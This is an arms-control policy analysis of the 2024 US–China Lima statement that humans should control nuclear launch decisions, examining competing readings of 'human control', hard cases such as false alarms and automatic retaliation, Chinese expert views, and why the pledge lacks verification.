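In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan. One strike targeted the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that command Pakistan's nuclear forces. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser had a motive to stress the danger. There is no report that Pakistan used AI to make the judgement, but Su and colleagues think such short warning gives Pakistan a strong incentive to do so in future.

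Suppose a state in this position has an AI warning system and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch. The other numbers here are invented. The system takes 10 seconds to find the missile, plot its course and compare it with known types. It reports an 80 per cent chance of a nuclear warhead and recommends launching before the command centre is hit. An officer needs 15 seconds to read the report and reach the head of government, who has 20 seconds left. The head of government approves the launch without time to consult a second radar crew, telephone the other capital or find out why the system gave a figure of 80 per cent and not 20.

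On the narrow reading, this state has kept human control because a person gave the order. On the middle reading it has not, because everything the leader knew came from one machine and the leader had no time to check it. On the wide reading, the state lost control earlier, when it let software detect and assess the missile with no person in charge.

Longer distances give China and the United States more time, although Su and colleagues note that US bases in the Asia-Pacific reduce this advantage. Even so, Shanahan writes that a state that launches on warning may have "mere minutes" to decide. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy nuclear weapons landed. His claim fits poorly with Cunningham's account, in which China stores its warheads away from its missiles in peacetime.

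China has traditionally planned to retaliate only after a nuclear attack. That plan comes close to meeting the middle reading without any new rule, because the explosions would confirm the attack independently of any warning software. Moving to launch on warning would remove that check, even if Xi still gave every order in person.

It is unclear how much China already uses AI for early warning. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that nobody had directly linked AI to China's new early-warning systems. Four months later, Saalman, relying partly on technical and media reports, listed radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment in which AI helps with situational awareness and decision-making. Neither publication shows that Chinese leaders would have to depend on AI in a crisis.

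### Four hard cases

#### A false alarm

In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was at fault. Petrov worked at the assessment step, which the narrow reading does not cover. Under that reading, a state could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still comply, as long as a leader gave the final order.

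*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) lists space debris and routine rocket launches among the things that might confuse such software. States have fought no nuclear wars and had few nuclear crises, so developers have little real data to train it on. The middle reading would allow the software only if leaders had other evidence and time to consider it. The wide reading would require a person to stay in charge of the assessment.

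#### Automatic retaliation after leaders are killed

A state that fears a surprise attack on its capital might build a system that retaliates automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the leaders stop responding. The Lima sentence seems to forbid such a system. A defender of the system could reply that the leaders made the decision when they switched it on, and that the machine only carries out their conditional order.

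The reply is weak because the machine determines whether the condition has been met, at a moment when the leaders can no longer correct or cancel the order. A faulty sensor and a broken telephone line could together start a nuclear war. So the narrow reading also rules out the system, unless "decision" includes one made months earlier by people who have since died. Neither government has said whether the word covers such a decision.

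China has reason to care about this case because it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and only a few people can authorise a launch. To protect its ability to retaliate, it could authorise surviving officers to launch instead of automating the decision. That would be compatible with all three readings, since the Lima sentence does not say which humans must keep control. But it would bring other dangers, such as an unauthorised launch by an officer who has lost contact with Beijing.

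#### A missile with two possible warheads

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Saalman lists it among the weapons for which China has used AI to improve guidance. Firing it with a conventional warhead is not a decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima sentence does not apply. But the same software might find the target and the same unit might launch the missile with either warhead. A state could therefore automate much of the process for conventional strikes and have the automation in place for nuclear ones.

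The two countries might also apply different standards. Saalman notes that the United States requires human control for nuclear weapons but only "human judgement" for conventional ones, which makes it harder to set rules for missiles that can carry either.

The other side has an even harder problem because it cannot see the warhead, as Pakistan found in 2025. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes a related danger that specialists call "entanglement", in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles or command links. An attack on the conventional forces can then look like an attempt to destroy the nuclear ones. Even if people ordered both the first strike and the reply, each side might have relied on software that misinterpreted its data.

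#### An uncrewed nuclear vehicle

Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that steers itself. On the narrow reading, a state could use such a weapon if a person ordered the attack and chose the target, and the vehicle only navigated, much like a slow missile.

The answer changes if the state sends the vehicle out on patrol and lets it decide later whether to attack. Sending it out is a human decision, but not a decision to use a nuclear weapon. If software then chose the time or the target, it would make at least part of the decision that the presidents said humans should control. A commander would also need a reliable way to call the vehicle back, and communicating with anything deep under water is difficult. The Lima sentence does not mention recall, though the American Posture Review comes closer to covering it by referring to decisions to "terminate"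 nuclear use.

### Chinese experts on the scope of the statement

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026), Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes the principle in the Lima statement as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control". This is broader than the official English text, which covers only the decision to use them. Sun also writes that the two countries drew "a clear red line" against some military uses of AI.

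Yet Sun does not think the line keeps AI out of nuclear command. Sun argues that "a complete ban on AI in NC3" would be "unrealistic" and that both countries should consider AI's possible benefits to nuclear systems as well as its risks. Sun wants them to divide nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risk at each one, and agree on specific red lines. This suggests that Sun does not think the Lima sentence already settles which steps are off limits. The article does not say where any of the new red lines should go.

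Sun does not explain at length why a total ban is unrealistic, but other sources suggest some reasons. Mennesson and Harjani point out that states have long automated parts of NC3, so a ban would require them to decide which existing software counts as AI. They might also disagree about what NC3 includes. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition also covers warning, planning and force management. A ban would also be hard to verify.

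Yuan, a China specialist at SIPRI, similarly sees some interest on both sides in restricting AI in NC3 "if not completely banning" it.

The Chinese authors collected by Su and Yuan all wrote before the Lima meeting, so they could not interpret the statement's wording, but their work shows what Chinese specialists thought should be left to humans. Su and Yuan found a general consensus among academics, policy experts and some PLA officers that AI should play only a supporting role in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision. This is close to the narrow reading. One author went further, arguing that people are unlikely to trust an AI system that cannot explain its instructions. That is nearer to the middle reading, although the author was predicting how people would behave, not proposing a rule.

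Beyond this consensus, Chinese specialists disagree about how much to use AI and where:

- On early warning, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make detection more reliable and misjudgement less likely. Another author quoted by Su and Yuan warned that false alarms from "intelligent" warning systems would be difficult to stop.
- On launchers, some authors thought that greater autonomy was technically achievable. They saw the obstacles as reliability, law, public opinion and the military's lack of trust. Others ruled out giving AI more than a supporting role even if the technology improved rapidly.

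The Lima sentence does not cover another Chinese concern on any reading. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of American military AI and strategic stability, argue that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons. They think this could encourage a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and recommend that China improve its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules. The Chinese fear that AI will help the United States track missile launchers raises a similar problem. If an American commander used AI to find the launchers and then ordered a conventional strike, no one would have decided to use a nuclear weapon, but Chinese leaders could still feel that they had to use their remaining missiles or lose them.

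### Whether the narrow reading misses the main dangers

Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) criticized pledges of human control in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They think AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war by misleading people than by replacing them. Even with a person in the loop, AI systems can report threats that don't exist, produce conclusions without showing the reasons for them, or be compromised by cyberattacks. Operators under pressure may accept the output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias, or may distrust a correct warning. Saltini and Pan conclude that pledges of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless each state can also show that an accidental launch is extremely unlikely.

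Saltini and Pan propose borrowing a method from nuclear power regulation. Engineers draw an "event tree", which starts with a fault and branches according to whether each safeguard catches it. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of an accident is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails. As an example, they suggest a limit of one accidental launch in 10 million years.

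Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that an AI warning system reports an imaginary attack once in ten years, and that backup sensors fail to correct it once in 1,000 times. The people who check the warning miss the error once in 100 times, and every error that they miss leads to a launch. The yearly risk is then:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This risk is one in a million, ten times the suggested limit. If the people are so rushed that they miss half the errors, it rises to one in 20,000. A person gives the order in both cases, so the narrow reading treats them alike, although the second is 50 times as dangerous.

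The usual reply is that the narrow reading still rules out automatic launch, in which nobody has a chance to notice the mistake. By the same numbers, the risk with no people in the chain would be one in 10,000. Careful people make the system 100 times safer than that, but rushed people make it only twice as safe. The narrow rule therefore greatly reduces the risk when leaders have good information and time, but does much less when they lack them. A government that accepts only the narrow reading could keep its promise and still lose most of the benefit.

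It is also unclear whether the rule forbids anything that a government wants to do. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, and considered automated launch authority one of the easier dangers to prohibit. Mennesson and Harjani, however, write that both China and the United States have been exploring AI within NC3. Su and colleagues warn that governments may change their positions if they come to believe that they must react at machine speed. The promise could therefore become useful if a government later wants automatic launch.

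According to Su and colleagues, officials from some states without nuclear weapons have raised a different objection in closed meetings. They worry that stressing human control may make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The Lima sentence does not endorse nuclear use, but none of the three readings rules out a nuclear attack ordered by a person with good information and plenty of time.

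## What the statement binds China to, and why it provides for no inspection

Even on the narrow reading, China promised in Lima that a person will decide whether to use its nuclear weapons. No law obliges Beijing to keep this political promise, and Washington has no agreed way to check whether it does. Mennesson and Harjani call the statement "a political declaration rather than a legally binding treaty". Sun makes no stronger claim, calling it an "important consensus" and a "shared understanding".

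### The force of a leaders' consensus

Chinese officials use the term "leaders' consensus" (元首共识) for a point on which two heads of state have agreed. They treat it as guidance for ministries, and lower-level officials often open later meetings with a promise to carry it out. Beijing has not defined the legal weight of such a consensus.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement that states conclude under international law. The title matters little, and even a joint communiqué can qualify if the governments meant to bind themselves. Little about the Lima meeting suggests that China and the United States meant to. The two governments published separate accounts, in which the presidents "affirmed the need" for human control, and Sullivan described the result to reporters as a basic principle to build on.

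A leaders' consensus may still carry considerable weight inside China. An officer who proposed an automatic launch system would contradict a position that Xi, the head of the Central Military Commission (CMC), took in person with an American president. But Xi could abandon the position without a vote, a formal notice or a public explanation.

New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, had a fixed term, exchanges of data, on-site inspections and a commission to handle disputes. The Lima statement has none of these:

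- There is no signature and no single text, so each government can rely on its own account.
- There are no definitions, so the two governments could disagree about whether a given system breaks the promise.
- There is no duration or withdrawal clause. Either side could drop the promise without telling the other.
- There is no exchange of data, so neither side learns what software the other uses in nuclear command.
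- There is no verification, meaning no way for one side to check that the other is keeping its word.
- There is no follow-up body. If American intelligence found signs of an automatic launch system in China, Washington would have no commission to take the complaint to.

Almost two years after Lima, Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) found that nuclear-armed states still had no accountability mechanisms for keeping a human in the loop. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, went further in a 2026 paper and wrote that governments had not yet made "formal commitments" to renounce machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own. The Arms Control Association, however, counts Lima among the commitments of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The two descriptions are compatible if "formal" means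 legally binding.

### The pledges of 1998 and 2022

China had made unverifiable nuclear promises with the United States before. On 27 June 1998, at a news conference in Beijing, presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The White House fact sheet, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), covers the pledge in one sentence and mentions no means of checking it. A Chinese account in Beijing Review (2009) presents the pledge as following from the "spirit" of a strategic partnership, just after a passage on Taiwan.

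According to Diamond, in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*, China had resisted the American proposal and insisted that Washington also promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but then gave way. In the USC U.S.-China Institute's transcript, *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin 江泽民 News Conference in Beijing, 1998*, a reporter asked whether the United States had made concessions in return, and Clinton said no. Jiang then went back over his own statement, saying "full stop" between the joint pledge on targeting and China's separate pledge of no first use, apparently so that nobody would treat them as a single pledge.

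Clinton said the pledge would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. That claim was too strong, since changing a missile's target does not stop anyone from launching it. Diamond cites critics who pointed out that crews could retarget the missiles in minutes and that neither side could verify the arrangement.

At the same summit, China agreed to let American officials visit to check how buyers used American high-technology exports, such as computers. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998), Berger described this as a procedure for verifying that the goods were where they were supposed to be. The promise about nuclear missiles had no such procedure and rested on trust.

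The other precedent is a joint statement of 3 January 2022 by the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022). Mo (2022), in *Nations say nuclear war can't be won*, reported that they also reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at each other or any other state.

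| | 1998 | 2022 | Lima, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Announcement at a joint news conference | One text from five governments | Separate readouts with nearly the same wording |
| Main promise | The two countries will not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other | Nuclear war must never be fought; no weapons are targeted at any state | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
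| Where evidence of a breach would be | Target data in the missiles' guidance systems | The same target data, or an actual nuclear war | Software and procedures inside the command system |
| Inspection | None | None | None |

The 2022 statement is firmer in form than Lima because all five governments issued the same text, but it has not been more effective. Its title includes the phrase "avoiding arms races", yet China's arsenal has kept growing, and Perry World House notes that President Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge France's. Neither country broke a specific term, because the statement sets no numerical limits.

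Beijing nonetheless treats such pledges as real achievements. The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, lists the 1998 pledge among China's efforts to reduce nuclear risk and credits China with having "promoted" the 2022 statement. The draft treaty on mutual no first use that China sent to the other four powers in 1994 belongs to the same tradition, since nobody can inspect a promise not to strike first. The lack of inspection in Lima was therefore normal for a Chinese nuclear pledge.

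### Whether the statement outlasted Biden

Unlike a treaty, which binds a state whoever governs it, a consensus between two leaders is less secure when one of them leaves office, as Biden did nine weeks after Lima. Chinese practice suggests that the consensus can survive this, since the white paper cites the 1998 pledge long after Clinton and Jiang had left power, without suggesting that it had lapsed. But the white paper's section on nuclear arms control mentions the pledges of 1998 and 2022 and omits the Lima statement, though it would have been an obvious place to include it. Elsewhere, the paper calls only for human control of "relevant" weapons systems.

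Chinese experts have continued to treat the statement as valid. In May 2026 Sun called it a "solid foundation" for further cooperation. Sun also noted that after Xi and Trump met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would keep cooperating on AI. Sun took this as a sign that Washington sees a need for engagement whichever party is in power. As Sun describes it, the Busan commitment was about AI in general, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons.

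Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University recommends that the two countries' leaders "reaffirm" the principle of keeping nuclear weapons under human control (Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). The word "reaffirm" implies that the principle still holds, but the advice also implies that a new president's endorsement would strengthen it. In Britain, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) made the same suggestion before the leaders' summit that May. Jiang and Sun are scholars who favour more dialogue with the United States, and neither speaks for the Chinese government.

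The Trump administration repeated its own human-in-the-loop policy that same month. So both governments were upholding some version of the principle on their own, whatever they thought of the Biden–Xi statement.

### China's case against binding transparency

The white paper is China's first on arms control since 2005, according to *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists based on the Chinese text. In the white paper, the government argues that nuclear transparency should build mutual trust and take account of each country's security, and that states should practice it "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions". That rules out an outside body with the right to demand information.

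China does not object to inspection in general. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, and it says this is more than any other member has received. It hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test-ban treaty. In the white paper it also supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on making fissile material for weapons, and a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

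These arrangements are multilateral and apply the same rules to everyone, or at least Beijing wants them to. They also ban or cap an activity without requiring China to reveal how its remaining nuclear forces would survive an attack. Nuclear inspections would expose weapons that China intends to keep and needs to hide, whereas chemical inspectors look for weapons that should not exist. The Chinese case against transparency concerns those nuclear weapons and rests on four premises.

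#### A small force survives partly by hiding

A country that promises not to strike first needs some of its missiles to survive an enemy's first strike. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert now at the Carnegie Endowment, listed "numerical & geographical" ambiguity among the things that make a small arsenal a credible deterrent (Zhao (2019), in *China and Arms Control*). An enemy that does not know how many missiles there are, or where they are, cannot be sure of destroying them all.

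A simple formula shows how much hiding can be worth:

surviving missiles = total × (1 − share located × chance of destroying a located missile)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 missiles and its enemy can destroy 90 per cent of those it locates. If the enemy has located half of them, 55 survive. If it has located 90 per cent, only 19 do. Missile defences that stop 15 missiles then leave 40 in the first case and 4 in the second, which is hardly any deterrent.

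One objection is that China's force is no longer so small. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) cites American intelligence predictions that China will have roughly 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, most of them able to reach the United States. In the example above, a country that built 400 missiles would keep 76 even if the enemy located 90 per cent of them, and 61 of those would get through missile defence. That is more than it had when its force was small and half hidden. A country with more missiles therefore has less need to keep everything secret.

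Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, the leading Chinese scholar on this question, accepts part of the objection. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a Chinese arms control tradition that puts military development ahead of reassurance and keeps a high level of secrecy, and finds that this tradition "faces new challenges" as China's capabilities grow. According to Rust, Wu thinks China may be entering a period in which it is confident enough in its arsenal's survival to join measures to reduce nuclear risk. The introduction to Wu's (2025) Lawfare essay is blunter, stating that it is time for China's approach "to evolve" and that the United States can help.

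China replies that survival depends on the attacker's capabilities as well as the size of the force. In the white paper, Beijing complains about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, and about American intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific. If the enemy's defences in the example could stop 60 missiles, the larger force would be left with 16 and would need secrecy again. This argument holds as long as American capabilities keep pace with China's build-up. If the build-up is faster, the argument weakens every year. Beijing publishes no warhead numbers, so outsiders have difficulty judging which is the case.

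#### Disclosure helps the stronger side

Exchanging the same information can affect two countries differently. The United States has about 3,700 warheads by Mennesson and Harjani's count. If it and China both published the locations of their land-based missiles, the United States might be able to destroy the missiles on China's list, but the American list would contain far more targets than China could attack. Wu describes China as "the weaker party in an asymmetric nuclear relationship", and argues that arms control theory based on American and Soviet experience does not easily apply to such a relationship.

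Chinese experts have therefore distrusted even modest American proposals. As Rust summarises Wu's account, they reasoned that China had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so most measures to reduce risk would add little safety and might weaken its ability to retaliate. Guo Xiaobing, who directs arms control research at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, said in a Huanqiu roundtable in early 2026 that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their series of treaties after reaching a rough balance at the end of the 1960s, when each could destroy the other. If that balance was a condition for the treaties, China has not yet met it.

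Secrecy can harm the weaker side too. When Beijing explains little, American planners tend to assume the worst and arm against it. Perry World House lists American worries about China's build-up among the obstacles to extending New START, and the loss of that treaty leaves China facing two rivals with no limits on their forces. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu concluded from the US–Soviet negotiations that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation help rivals avoid miscalculation, and proposed that Beijing learn from those negotiations.

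Rust gives a reason for secrecy that has less to do with advantage. In this argument, hiding is part of a strategy of absorbing an attack and then retaliating, so more openness might mean China was moving away from that strategy and would not necessarily be good news. This is plausible for the locations of missiles but less so for an overall total, which would not reveal where to aim.

#### Intentions come before capabilities

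The government argues in the white paper that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" in current conditions, and that no first use is the most practical form of transparency. It cites the two white papers on arms control and ten on national defence that it has published since 1995, and six reports on how it carries out the NPT. It also claims to have the most stable and predictable policy of any nuclear power.

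The premise reflects a wider Chinese view that good political relations have to come first. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) reports that Chinese officials say the two countries should stabilise their relationship before they take on nuclear issues. Rust finds the same order in the white paper, where preventing crises comes before managing them and Beijing condemns countries that create crises while calling for ways to reduce nuclear risk. China followed this logic in 2024 when it suspended arms control talks because of Taiwan.

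Critics usually object that intentions can change overnight and cannot be inspected, whereas missiles take years to build and satellites can often observe the work. Beijing answers that its no-first-use policy has not changed since 1964. But it has been vague about some of its intentions. The Arms Control Association notes that the white paper's language on early warning and rapid response stops short of confirming the American claim that China is preparing to launch on warning. Whether China would fire before enemy warheads land and what human control means are both questions about policy, not about the number or location of its weapons, so by its own standard Beijing should be willing to answer them.

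#### The largest arsenals should move first

China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. It says they should make deep cuts that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and that other nuclear powers should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". China has some 600 warheads, about a sixth as many as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia, which has about 4,300. If China had 1,000, it would still have little more than a quarter of today's American total.

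The white paper does not say how far the others would have to cut. Critics see this as a way to avoid ever negotiating. The Arms Control Association writes that Beijing has relied on the formula "to avoid serious arms control discussions", and the Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that China avoids committing to transparency or to limits on its growing forces. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) concludes that Beijing is more interested in equalising its deterrence relationship with the United States than in arms control. Guo's history suggests that equalising might be a step towards arms control, though Beijing has not said that it would negotiate once the relationship was equal.

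The dispute continued in 2026. Chatham House reported before the May summit that China had already refused to discuss the growth of its arsenal. But Trump told reporters on the way home that a "denuclearization" proposal had come up in his talks with Xi, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026).

#### How far the case applies to human control

These premises are mainly about warheads, missiles and where they are, which the Lima statement does not address. A rule that a person must order a launch does not reveal how many missiles China has, and a country with ten warheads can follow it as easily as one with 4,000. The demand that the countries with the largest arsenals move first therefore gives China no reason to keep quiet about human control, and the preference for explaining intentions is a reason to say more.

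The premises about hiding and the stronger side still apply, because China's command system also has to survive an attack. They support refusing foreign inspection of that system, but they do much less to explain why Beijing has not said what it means by "human control".

### Why human control is hard to verify

Verification usually depends on things that are large, slow to change and possible to count, and software is none of these. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and a satellite can photograph it.

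A command program could have two settings, one that recommends a launch and waits for an officer to approve it, and one that sends the order itself. Inspectors could watch an officer approve a simulated order on Monday, and a technician could change the setting on Tuesday. The building, computers and missiles would all look the same, and the officer would still be at the desk.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, and compare it with a new one on a later visit. This would reveal a change to the copy they examined, but not whether the military had another copy elsewhere, or had changed the program after the first visit and restored it before the next. A fingerprint also would not show what the program does. Reading the code may not show this either if the system learns from data, since even the developers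 often cannot explain why such a system reached a given result.

A stricter promise about the human role would require more intrusive inspection. On the narrow reading, inspectors would need to establish only that a person gives the order. On the middle reading, they would also have to judge whether that person has independent information and enough time, which they could do only by watching realistic crisis exercises.

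Proving even the narrow promise would require very intrusive inspections. China would have to show inspectors every route by which an order can reach a launcher, so they could confirm that none bypasses a person. That would reveal backup links, how officers check that an order is real, and what happens if Beijing stops responding. An enemy could use this information to cut off the leadership or send false orders. China's State Council Information Office describes the country's nuclear command as "highly centralized" and its process as streamlined. A system with few decision-makers and short chains of command has fewer targets, so each one is more valuable to an attacker. Jiang also worries that cyberattacks on satellite ground stations could compromise nuclear command, and an inspection might help an attacker choose which stations to hit.

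The absence of inspection should not be attributed to Chinese secrecy alone. The United States would have similar reasons for keeping foreign inspectors away from its networks, and Mennesson and Harjani describe both governments as opaque about AI in nuclear command. Nothing in Sullivan's account suggests that Washington asked for inspection in Lima.

Verification might matter less here than for a limit on warheads, because each leader has his own reasons to keep control of the weapons. A government that wanted to deter an attack would also have little reason to build a secret automatic system, since it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. A gradual loss of human control is more likely. Engineers might add software that filters warnings, then software that ranks the options, until the person giving the order has little left to decide. The government would then have broken the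 Lima statement without choosing to, and might not notice.

### What China could show without opening its command system

Outside experts have suggested several measures that would go further than the one-sentence statement but stop short of inspection. Chinese experts or officials accept some of them in part.

Published doctrine would be the easiest option. China already says that its units act only on the orders of the CMC and that laws and "reliable technical means" prevent unauthorised or accidental launches. It could add a sentence on which decisions it will not give to software, without describing any equipment. It could do this in its national report to the NPT review conference. The United States, Russia and France all addressed human control in their reports for the 2026 conference, according to the Arms Control Association, whose survey records no such Chinese passage. Beijing says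 it prefers openness about policies, so it is hard to see why it would object in principle. It may be staying general to keep its options open while the technology changes.

Agreeing on definitions would reveal even less, and China has experience with it. The five nuclear powers have produced two editions of a glossary of key nuclear terms, and in the white paper Beijing takes credit for leading the work. A third edition could define "human control." Su and colleagues recommend that governments clarify what each of them means by the term and which functions it covers. Jiang also supports working on a definition, but wants researchers to go first. Jiang calls for research into what "meaningful human control" looks like in practice and for more unclassified study of real military uses of AI.

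A government could go a step further and describe its safeguards, such as how it tests software before using it near nuclear weapons or what a system does when it fails, without naming the system. Perry World House points out that much military AI has commercial origins, so the standards for testing it are already partly public. Two governments could refer to those standards in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. Jiang supports "fail-safe" mechanisms, which keep a fault from causing a launch, as a supplement to human control, but does not recommend describing them to the Americans.

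Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they reduce the risks, followed by independent audits. China might accept the reports if it decided what went into them, since it already reports voluntarily on its military spending. It seems unlikely to accept audits. Sun writes that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons makes mutual transparency difficult in the near term, and advises the two countries to build on agreed principles before "rushing into" substantive military talks or technical cooperation.

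Chatham House suggests reversing the usual order by having one government first explain how it understands the other's AI systems and why they worry it. The other could then correct any mistakes. China could take part by commenting on American fears, without having to describe its own system. But China would still reveal something by correcting a mistake or refusing to.

China has also shown it can share useful information about particular events. It has a signed agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and in September 2024 it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These notices disclose the time and direction of a launch but not where the rest of the force is hidden.

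Sha Zukang, a retired ambassador who helped design China's arms control policy, has suggested a more general change. He said Beijing could declare that it will take part in nuclear disarmament and "certainly get involved in nuclear transparency effort", according to Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*. Sha was speaking for himself, and the white paper did not adopt the idea in any specific form.

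Other countries still could not verify a published rule directly, but they could more easily catch China breaking it. If Beijing wrote that no software may send a launch order that the CMC has not approved, a leaked manual, a defector or an intercepted exercise could later provide evidence of a violation. The Lima sentence is so general that Beijing could explain away most such evidence.

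## Why Beijing accepted the statement

Although the statement is general, Beijing had passed up several chances to endorse something like it before Xi affirmed the principle in person in November 2024. It did not take up a public American appeal in May that year, suspended arms control talks in July and declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint in September.

No Chinese official appears to have publicly explained why Beijing accepted the statement. The foreign ministry's accounts of the meeting give no reasons for the nuclear clause. The available explanations come from the Americans who negotiated the statement and from scholars, some of them Chinese, who mostly infer Beijing's motives from its behaviour.

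Some of these explanations show only why China could agree. China's no-first-use policy, for example, dates from 1964, so it may have made the pledge acceptable, but it cannot explain why China accepted it in November 2024 and not a year earlier.

### The American account of the negotiation

Lawfare reports that after the Woodside summit ended without a pledge, Biden's aides told the *New York Times* that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Sullivan told PBS in 2026 that he had held "a series of very high level engagements" with his Chinese counterpart, and that together they had prepared the presidents' decision to open talks on AI.

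The one formal session of those talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper article, cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who now directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, called the session "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations about the agenda. Sullivan is kinder, writing that the delegations produced no significant results but identified areas of risk that needed more work.

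Accounts conflict on whether the delegations discussed nuclear weapons in Geneva. The Washington Times (2024) reported on 24 June that Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council had disclosed China's disagreement with the American policy on human control, and that Beijing had rejected the policy in Geneva. Reuters, whose wording appears in VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, said the talks were not believed to have covered the subject. Chhabra had helped lead the American team, so he was the better-placed source, but the newspaper paraphrased him on the crucial point rather than quoting him.

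Sullivan gives two reasons for China's reluctance. He said in the 2026 newspaper article that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement would "open daylight" between Moscow and Beijing. Sullivan believes China eventually agreed because Xi and Wang were convinced in principle that AI called for some cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. This would explain why China was slow to accept the statement, but not why it accepted when it did.

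Sullivan also says the negotiation took more than a year. If so, China was already in private talks when it made its public refusals in 2024, and it may not have changed its mind between September and November. Chinese diplomats would have had little reason to concede in Seoul a point that Xi could later settle with Biden, which would help explain the refusals. No Chinese source confirms this.

The Americans never claimed to have stopped a Chinese plan to remove human control of nuclear weapons, and according to the White House transcript, Sullivan saw no imminent risk of one. Beijing therefore gave up an option that even the American negotiators did not think it was about to use.

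### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies something about when China should have agreed, to what wording, or how it should have presented the result.

| Explanation | What it could explain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge cost nothing because it matched Chinese practice | Why China could agree | China accepts whenever another government asks |
| It required no disclosure | Why China could agree | China accepts other pledges that involve no inspection |
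| The wording was narrower than in earlier requests | Both the agreement and its timing | China declines texts that also cover warning and analysis |
| Beijing could treat it as AI governance, not arms control | Why China could agree | Chinese texts list it under AI, and it survives the freeze on arms control talks |
| It was a bilateral text between equals | Both | China declines the same idea in declarations led by the United States or its allies |
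| Unofficial talks had prepared the wording | Both | Official acceptance follows soon after experts agree |
| Beijing also feared machine error | Why China could agree | China wants the rule to cover warning systems, where many errors begin |
| It helped relations through the change of president | Why China agreed in November 2024 | China agrees only after the US election and gives the pledge prominence |

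### A cheap pledge that China had still refused

Before the Woodside summit, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". He thought nuclear command was an ideal candidate because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

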